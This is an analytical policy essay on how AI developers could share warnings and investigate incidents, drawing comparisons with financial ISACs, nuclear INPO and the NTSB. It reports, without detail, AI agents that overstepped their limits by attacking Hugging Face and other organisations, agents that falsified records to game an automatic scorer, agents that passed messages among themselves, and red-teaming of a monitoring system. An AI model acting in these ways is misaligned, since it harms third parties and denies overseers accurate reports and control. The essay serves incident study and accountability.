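FS-ISAC forbids members to pass information labelled amber or red to anyone outside the membership. The labels have no legal force of their own, but members agree by contract to follow the rules. A red label would not stop a state attorney general from obtaining a document by subpoena.

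Anonymity would also protect AI developers less than it protects banks. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so it is hard to tell which bank sent a warning. In a group of six developers, each recipient would have only five possible senders to consider, and a detail such as "tens of thousands of agents" might narrow them to one or two.

When one member is attacked, FS-ISAC helps the others defend themselves. If a bank ignores a known flaw and loses money, its peers may learn where the attack came from, but FS-ISAC doesn't investigate why the bank ignored the flaw.

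### Whether members share

Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that firms left to choose will share nothing. Liu, Zafar and Au reached a similar view of the banks' centre in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2014). They argued that under its membership rules a firm did best by reading other firms' reports and withholding its own, and that the resulting failure to get members to contribute had undermined the centre's purpose. They proposed combining membership with insurance against breaches, so that members would bear part of one another's losses and gain by helping each other avoid them. Their argument rests on a model and a simulation, not on records of what members shared.

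Such counts are scarce because ISACs keep their members' submissions confidential. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attacks. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared through it had fallen by 93% in two years, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The service probably had many readers and few contributors, since the number fell so quickly.

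Usefulness is harder to measure. Bouwman and colleagues tried to measure it in *Helping Hands* (2022), a study of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared warnings about online attacks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The volunteers mostly collected what the security industry already knew. They were most useful on Covid-related threats, though these accounted for fewer than 4% of the web domains on their blocklist. Existing security tools had already caught only about a quarter of the Covid-related domains, compared with 58% of the whole list.

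This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, since hardly anyone else sees a frontier model misbehave in training. But a warning about a model's behaviour would take an engineer days to follow up, whereas a malicious domain is easy to check and block. Nobody seems to have studied whether companies act on warnings that take so long to follow up.

### The developers' agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities of concern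 include skill at cyberattacks, making biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Only members may take part. They may use the information they receive only for nine safety or security purposes, including evaluating models, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has published little about how they work. The limit on use is sensible but would be as hard to enforce as any confidentiality agreement between rivals.

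The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with leading AI companies outside the forum.

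Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The forum doesn't say how many warnings members sent, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or what any recipient changed as a result. It names no case in which one company's warning prevented harm at another. Its progress report could read the same whether one of six members was active or all six were. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since publishing a collection of jailbreaks would help attackers, but the forum could publish the number of warnings without endangering anyone.

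Nearly everything the forum describes starts with an outsider attacking a model. The agreement could also cover attacks by a model, because the third category includes autonomy and cyberattacks. It doesn't clearly cover what caused them, such as a reward that taught the model to cheat or a manager's decision to let a test continue.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the forum published an issue brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

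- **Information sharing** is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to prevent trouble.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own staff.

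The distinction matters because a company will share less if its informal warning to a rival also triggers a legal duty to report. The forum also warns that regulators who demand a root cause too soon will get unreliable answers. The summer's events support that warning, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had to revise their first explanations.

The forum argues that mandatory reporting should cover a narrow, precisely defined set of events, and that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. A good reason for this is that a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. One would also expect the forum to take this position because its members would have to file the reports.

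The brief is dated 12 May 2026. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages that week. Once staff noticed the messages, they were a good subject for a voluntary warning by the forum's reasoning, but the other five members apparently heard nothing until August.

A joint investigation doesn't fit any of the three activities. The affected developer leads the incident response and may hire consultants to help find the root cause. Nobody in this scheme is assigned to compare the causes of similar incidents at two companies.

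### The forum after July 2026

There appears to be no public evidence that the forum passed on a warning about the July incidents or organised a comparison of them. The warnings on record came from OpenAI's public announcement and from Irregular. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other AI companies following OpenAI with incidents of their own, so the announcement worked like an alert marked "clear".

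The forum's members may have talked a great deal in private. Confidentiality hides a sharing group's successes as well as its failures, so engineers at six companies could have compared notes in July without outsiders knowing. But Thinking Machines and Replit, whose executives publicly asked OpenAI for details, don't belong to the forum and would not have been included.

### Cooperation against copying

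The best-documented exchange through the forum concerns outsiders copying members' models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common, but the American companies' terms of service forbid competitors to use it on their models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated despite well-known tension between their chief executives.

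The forum's head testified that members had not discussed how to counter such copying. That testimony may have referred to an earlier period, or the companies may have shared signs of copying without discussing a common response, an approach their antitrust lawyers would prefer.

A developer would more readily share a report that it is being copied than an account of its own failure. The company reporting the copying is the victim, so it admits no fault and gives nobody grounds to sue. Its rivals probably face the same copier, so they have information to offer in return. If the warning works, it sets back an outsider rather than a member of the group. OpenAI gets none of these advantages from an honest account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

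The ISACs developed under similar conditions, because criminals and foreign spies attack all the banks. This pattern is not proof. The reports on copying come from anonymous sources, and private exchanges about failures would be less likely to leak because companies have less reason to boast of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also published a lot about their own failures in 2026, but they released it to everyone and controlled the wording themselves.

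### The proposed AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an official centre, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would run it to share information about AI security threats among essential industries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still going around the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. Andersen also worried, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that a badly designed centre might lead the industry to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. The centre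 does not appear to have opened since.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse under the Treasury that, according to CyberScoop, was already receiving reports when officials announced it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it uses advanced AI to find software flaws in essential industries and coordinates the repairs, and that companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle could have helped with the flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, but its role does not appear to include investigating why a model went looking for them.

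A presidential task force on AI may come closer. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that in November its members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share security information, but adopted none. CISA, which has the most experience of working with ISACs, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. This could hamper the task force's work with the operators of essential services, according to experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

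The legal protection for such exchanges is also uncertain. The antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry groups want another ten years. Homeland Security has revived a council where companies discuss threats with officials, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes the organisation's security chief as saying that companies relied on that protection to speak candidly.

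#### What an AI-ISAC should cover

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that the Action Plan's version would serve industries that use AI but leave out the companies that build it. They would include five developers, the big cloud companies and the intelligence agencies. One of the five developers, xAI, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They also want explicit antitrust protection for sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data, which existing exemptions may not cover.

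In their research agenda, Gekker and colleagues go further and describe a dedicated body that would collect incidents, near misses and failures specific to AI, as well as warnings about attackers. They credit the forum with some coordination but find gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day procedures. They suggest tying the benefits of membership to a duty to report incidents, which would reduce free-riding. They also advise treating the centre's own systems as a valuable target, since an intruder could read every member's weaknesses at once.

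IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres instead of creating a new body. This makes sense for attacks on banks or hospitals that involve AI, since people in those industries already know one another, but it makes less sense for a developer's near miss while training a model, which a hospital's security team could do nothing about.

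Another proposal, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, would start by adding AI to the 16 industries the federal government treats as critical, with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Developers would then get free government help, including intelligence about threats. A former official told Johnson to expect departments to fight over who leads.

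A centre that depends on government may also be fragile. States and cities share an ISAC, and Senate Democrats complained in 2026 that Homeland Security was undermining it as AI made attacks more dangerous. Banks pay for their own centre, FS-ISAC. That arrangement takes longer to set up but is harder for a new administration to undo.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. The promise fits what happened in July better than the forum's three categories do, because it concerns incidents directly. But the signatories set no deadline for alerts, and a promise about serious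 incidents may not cover near misses, which competitors would otherwise never hear about.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

ISAC members are free to ignore the warnings they receive. American nuclear operators learned how dangerous this can be and set up a stricter system.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Little harm followed, because the reactor was running at low power and somebody noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The warning hadn't reached the operators, who made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

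The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set higher standards for itself and to study its operating experience systematically. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and all of them joined.

INPO analyses events that its members report, picks out the significant ones and recommends changes to every plant. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies also inspects each plant for a couple of weeks, watching people work and checking whether managers have acted on earlier recommendations. The plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5, and the industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting.

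| | FS-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands of financial firms | Six AI developers | Every US nuclear operator |
| What they share | Mainly signs of outside attacks | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Events at their own plants |
| Who checks that members act on it | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known | Visiting teams, about every two years |

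#### Why the operators accepted inspection

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, the main reason for nuclear operators to want one another inspected is that an accident at one plant could harm them all. Most Americans couldn't have named the company that ran Three Mile Island, but they knew it was nuclear. After the accident, the federal regulator held up licences for new plants, whoever owned them. A careful operator could therefore lose its investment because of a careless one in another state.

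Financial incentives reinforced this. By law, if one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, similar to what Liu, Zafar and Au later recommended for banks.

The operators also had little to lose by being frank. In 1979 most were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator in Ohio couldn't take customers from one in Pennsylvania.

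Even then, pressure from peers was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. The letter was effective partly because the regulator had already shown that it would close a plant.

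INPO also withholds information from the public. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold INPO's reports on plant events from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. This confidentiality probably makes managers more candid, but local residents can't find out what grade their plant received.

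#### How far AI developers resemble them

AI developers share some of one another's risks. They use the same suppliers, as the Irregular cases showed, and a disaster at one developer could bring new restrictions on all of them. But they have not yet behaved as though they shared a reputation. In July Anthropic compared its incidents favourably with OpenAI's, and Meta blamed its supplier. The penalties have not fallen on everyone either, since California sued only OpenAI. A company that can hope to gain customers from a rival's accident has less reason to help prevent one.

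AI developers have no common fund that makes Google pay when OpenAI's agents damage a third party's systems, and they need no federal licence that a regulator could withdraw. Inspecting one another would also be harder for them than it was for the nuclear utilities. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn many secrets that would win customers, while an engineer who inspects another utility's reactor learns few, because one company's electricity is the same as another's.

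Such a body can exist among competitors. INPO has survived even though many American nuclear plants have sold their power in competitive markets since the 1990s. But by then its members had worked together for more than a decade, and founding it among rivals might have been much harder.

The developers could follow up on warnings as INPO does, but without inspectors. Within a month of each serious warning, every other member could tell the forum whether it had looked for the same problem, how it had looked and what it had found. With six members, that means five short replies. An engineer could describe a search of the logs without revealing a reward design or a launch date, and the other members would at least notice if a company never replied.

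## Who investigates: independence, access and the right to publish

INPO's inspectors can enter any American nuclear plant because every operator has agreed to let them in. Outsiders have investigated AI incidents mostly when a developer invited them, and the developer has usually decided what they could see and print. People argue about whether such an inquiry is "independent", but that word covers several separate questions:

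- Who sets the scope, meaning the dates, models and questions the inquiry covers?
- Who selects the evidence?
- Who pays?
- Can the investigator compel people to answer and hand over records?
- Who can redact the report?
- Can the investigator publish over the company's objection?

An inquiry can do well on independence, access or the right to publish and badly on the others. A professor who takes no money from a developer but reads only the forty transcripts it selected is easy to mislead. A consultant on the developer's payroll might do better with a contract that guaranteed full access and publication. In the investigations of 2026, money mattered less than scope and access, though readers often ask about it first.

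### What METR asked for and what OpenAI gave

On 28 July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a proposal for outside investigations. METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI the next evening, so their visit shows how much of the proposal one developer was willing to grant.

METR wanted developers to keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder reports that METR wanted access to transcripts, staff and models, and also wanted to run automated searches over the training data to count how often similar misconduct had occurred during training. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. These tests give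 better evidence of a cause than searches, which can show only that the misconduct was already present in training. But they are expensive, and outsiders can't run them without the developer's data and computers.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues transcripts and answers from its staff, but the causes of the behaviour were outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had shut it off and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant no outsider could test how much further the model would have gone.

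OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers had seven questions to answer about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Full answers to all seven would not necessarily have told the public why OpenAI had trained agents that would do this, or why its staff had let the tests continue.

The researchers had more influence over the evidence. OpenAI originally planned to have them on its premises for two days, but it invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, after they had questioned how it assembled the data and pointed out gaps in private reports. They couldn't demand these visits, but it probably helped that OpenAI knew they were going to publish and that a public list of gaps would have looked bad.

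Six days was still little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case the analysing agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to check, judged that description too harsh. The researchers found no evidence that either agent did this on purpose. Even so, it would be better to have a different company's model read the transcripts, and a joint investigation could arrange that more easily than OpenAI could alone.

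METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and the free access was worth a little over 0.5% of that. METR could therefore have paid for the access, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts, and that kind of dependence is much harder to remove.

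Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

OpenAI's right to redact non-public information was close to a veto, because almost everything the researchers learned was non-public, but OpenAI did not use it that way. METR's main safeguard was a statement at the top of the report, which would have warned readers if OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it.

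### The objection to invited investigators

Several critics think an inquiry on these terms isn't independent at all. OpenAI decided whether to allow an investigation, what it covered and what the public could read, and it can decide not to invite METR next time. A reader of METR's earlier report on four developers commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

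Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in Fortune that the public knew about the summer's incidents only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. This is true of Anthropic but less true of OpenAI, whose victim had spoken first. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter accusing OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability". The letter asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment.

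METR replies that voluntary access is worth having, particularly early on. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when Wijk and colleagues arrived, and their questions prompted it to compile data it had not compiled before. An investigator with full legal powers who arrived a year later might find that the company had deleted the logs and the engineers had left. METR also wants developers to feel that they can admit to misconduct without being punished, since nobody can force them to admit it.

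The results give METR's side some support. Its researchers contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive, and OpenAI let them publish this. OpenAI also kept working with METR afterwards. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

But the critics are right that readers can't correct for the bias METR admits to. A sceptical reader can discount all of a report that a company paid for, but here the reader knows only that a wish to be invited back affected some decisions, not which ones. The conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI are the safest, because the researchers had no reason to exaggerate them. Readers have more reason to be careful about what the report left out.

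Cotra, one of the three researchers, offers a partial answer. She thinks investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the investigators were competent or too friendly. Outsiders would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made every difficult judgement correctly. She admits that her team fell short of this, because it described its methods but didn't publish the instructions it gave its AI agents. Those instructions would have been worth including because the agents did so much of the reading.

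### How Anthropic's terms changed

Anthropic used to have more control over METR's work than OpenAI did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto publication of their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They saw only the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not most of the facts behind it.

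In September Anthropic agreed to a much broader arrangement for its own incidents. METR would investigate for eight weeks, and Anthropic's staff would be free to share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began in September, they would have ended in November, but METR's home page on 5 December featured its work on OpenAI's incident and on the speed of Anthropic's research, and nothing on the Anthropic break-ins. METR may still be writing, or it may still be discussing redactions with Anthropic. Until METR publishes, the public has only Anthropic's account of why Claude attacked real organisations.

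On 14 October, METR also published new general terms for working with companies, which it applied in its November review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could say publicly that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. These terms prevent a company from redacting evidence secretly, though readers still can't see what was removed.

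A day later, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does. That would fix the worst weakness of the OpenAI visit, where the researchers often had to request records without knowing which ones existed.

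A milder problem is that people who share an office with a team for months tend to see things its way, and may find it awkward to accuse a colleague of ignoring a warning. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares more clearly than the one on operational dependence, because it uses a large amount of free model access from several developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

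Anthropic is talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which recently investigated a developer's agents from the victim's side. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is useful, but the terms of the auditor's work matter more, because a developer can keep its promise by hiring an auditor and showing it very little. There has been some work on standardising these terms. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard covering the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations.

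### Holding four rivals' information at once

METR's May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the closest precedent for how one body might handle competitors' evidence in a joint investigation. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR wrote the public report itself, and none of the companies had the right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication so they could point out errors.

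This division of powers is sensible. A company needs some say over its own secrets, but if each of the four had held a veto over the whole text, the one most nervous about disclosure would have decided what the public read about the others.

The other terms would suit a joint investigation much less well. Any company could withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. If five developers joined an incident inquiry on those terms and the one with the worst record left, the public would read a report on four developers without knowing about the fifth, and would think the industry safer than it was. METR says it let companies withdraw without disclosure partly to protect its relationships with them.

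METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor important to its main assessment. That was defensible in a report on general risk, but comparison is usually the reason for a joint investigation. If three developers' models were given the same faulty test and only one model attacked, the investigators have to report that difference.

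### How air-accident investigators use the companies involved

Critics of the METR arrangement often say that AI needs something like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB is independent of the companies involved in a crash but relies heavily on their engineers, through what it calls the party system.

After a crash, the board's lead investigator decides which organisations can help and makes them parties to the inquiry. An organisation's staff, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply technical experts. After an airliner crash, the parties typically include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, is always a party.

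The experts join working groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders, each led by an NTSB investigator. They examine the wreckage together and help establish the facts, most of which the board later publishes. The engine maker's engineer may be the only person present who knows what a particular mark on a turbine blade means, and the airline's engineer can object if the explanation is too convenient for the engine maker.

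Lawyers and people acting for insurers or damages claimants can't represent a party. A party needs the board's permission to release information about the investigation. In 2018 Tesla published its own account of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, stressing that the driver had ignored warnings. The board removed Tesla as a party, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. In its final report, the board blamed both the limits of Autopilot and the driver's distraction.

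Once the facts have been gathered, the companies no longer take part in the investigation, though they may send the board their own proposed findings. The board's staff write the analysis, and its five members, whom the president appoints, vote on the probable cause. After a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that the evidence did not show a fault in the rudder and suggested that the pilot had pushed the rudder pedals the wrong way. In 1999 the board concluded that the rudder had most likely jammed and moved opposite to the pilot's command.

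US law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. The rule covers the board's conclusions, so lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports and collect their own evidence. It makes it somewhat easier for an engineer to be frank, because the board's opinion about the cause can't be used against the engineer's employer in such a lawsuit.

| | METR at OpenAI | The NTSB after a crash |
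|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the subject | The board |
| Who selects the evidence | OpenAI, which added more when the researchers found gaps | The board, with help from the parties |
| Who pays | METR's donors, apart from OpenAI's free model access | Taxpayers, though the parties pay their own experts |
| Power to compel answers | None | Subpoenas |
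| Who can redact | OpenAI, for nearly anything non-public | The board, within limits set by law |
| Right to publish over an objection | Guaranteed only for the scope and terms | Yes |

The power to issue subpoenas explains much of the rest of the table. A company that leaves an NTSB investigation must still hand over its records but can no longer help interpret them. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating with METR, there would have been no investigation.

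The board can also publish a company's trade secret if public safety requires it, after giving the company notice and usually a chance to comment. It may never release a cockpit sound recording, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant words. A similar rule for AI could let investigators quote the passages of a chain of thought that explain an incident while the developer keeps the rest confidential.

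#### RAND's criticism

The party system has an inherent conflict of interest. The board asked the research organisation RAND to examine its methods, and Lebow and colleagues reported in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that the companies best placed to help after a crash are also the ones that victims' families are most likely to sue. These companies' experts have a reason to steer the inquiry away from their employers' mistakes, so the public can reasonably suspect them of it even when they don't. Lawyers stay out of the working groups but can still advise the companies that send the engineers.

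RAND thought the danger was greatest in complicated accidents where the aircraft's design was in question. In those cases the board most needs the manufacturer's knowledge and is least able to check it. The study advised the board to draw more on experts with nothing at stake, such as those at NASA, universities and military laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the system.

This criticism applies even more strongly to AI. Aircraft engineers at a university can test a rudder valve without Boeing's help, but hardly anyone outside the leading developers has trained a frontier model, and the most informative tests require access to the developer's own model and computers. An AI board that relied on OpenAI's engineers to explain OpenAI's training would have trouble noticing if those engineers left something out.

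Engineers from a rival developer could notice, which is the best argument for including them. But the NTSB does not normally include competitors. Airbus doesn't join an inquiry into a Boeing crash merely because it also builds airliners. Under the board's test, the parties to the Hugging Face incident would have been OpenAI, Hugging Face and perhaps JFrog, whose software the agents exploited. Anthropic would not have been a party. But in the cases involving Irregular, three competing developers and the testing firm could all have qualified if somebody had treated the cases as one accident.

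A rival's engineers would also have a conflict of interest, since their employer gains if the findings are harsh. That is probably easier to manage than the conflict of a developer investigating itself, because the developer under investigation will be quick to object to an unfair accusation from a rival, but nobody may notice what it leaves out of its own report.

### Duties to report and powers to investigate

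AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, but none of them creates anything like the NTSB. An authority that can investigate, rather than only receive reports, can find out whether a developer's account is true and complete.

The table gives the main rules as lawmakers adopted them. California's law is SB 53 of 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act sets the general duty, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details for developers of the most capable models.

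| | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | A new office at the state's financial regulator | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
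| European Union | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand documents, test models, appoint experts and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July and to California by 4 August. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so these deadlines would have done little to speed up disclosure. They could have made a real difference for a near miss such as the one in early July.

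It is far from certain that the incident met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this showed no such risk. A company that feared a lawsuit might therefore not report the incident, although a cautious one would report it anyway.

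A developer can also comply with a reporting law without explaining much. If it holds back details, as California says OpenAI did, the attorney general can use subpoenas and the courts to get them. But an attorney general's job is to establish whether a company broke the law, and a company under that kind of investigation will have its lawyers in every meeting, which the NTSB rightly doesn't allow.

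#### Europe's stronger powers

The European Commission comes closest to having an investigator's powers. It can require a developer to provide information. If that doesn't settle whether the developer has complied, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it has used them to investigate the summer's incidents.

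Its power to do so might be disputed. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI had no plans to release its internal research model, so it could argue that the act did not cover the agent that did most of the damage. That argument would not work for a model it was already selling in Europe.

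The code of practice handles the timing of explanations well. A developer sends a short first report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include a root-cause analysis where the developer has one. This timetable lets developers revise their explanations, as OpenAI and Anthropic both had to. But the developer still writes the analysis. Meta, which refused to sign the code in 2025, remains bound by the act, which has no such timetable.

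None of these laws requires developers to tell their competitors anything. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. This confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be honest with the state, but it also means a dangerous fault could stay in a government file for months while other developers keep training models with the same problem.

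### Congress and later proposals

The US Congress can compel testimony, but so far it has mostly relied on requests. According to IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and how it had responded, with answers due by 1 October. His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Hawley's statement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

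METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony also covers patterns across the industry and how to anticipate further incidents. METR was in a slightly odd position, because the senators were relying on a nonprofit that had seen the evidence with OpenAI's permission, while OpenAI's chief executive stayed away.

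A congressional inquiry could look at matters that OpenAI kept out of METR's scope, such as its managers' decisions. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress is better at this than at finding a fault in training data, because few of its staff could run a frontier model. Senators also want to win arguments with one another, which can make it harder for engineers to decide what to say.

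Most of the changes legislators have proposed deal with prevention. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on developing systems that surpass human abilities. An opinion article in Common Dreams responds that Congress should also limit what agents may do, require incident reports and have outsiders evaluate models before release. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes progress on SB 813, a California bill about independent verification organisations. These organisations would check whether a developer met a safety standard, which could prevent some incidents but is a different task from investigating what went wrong at a particular company.

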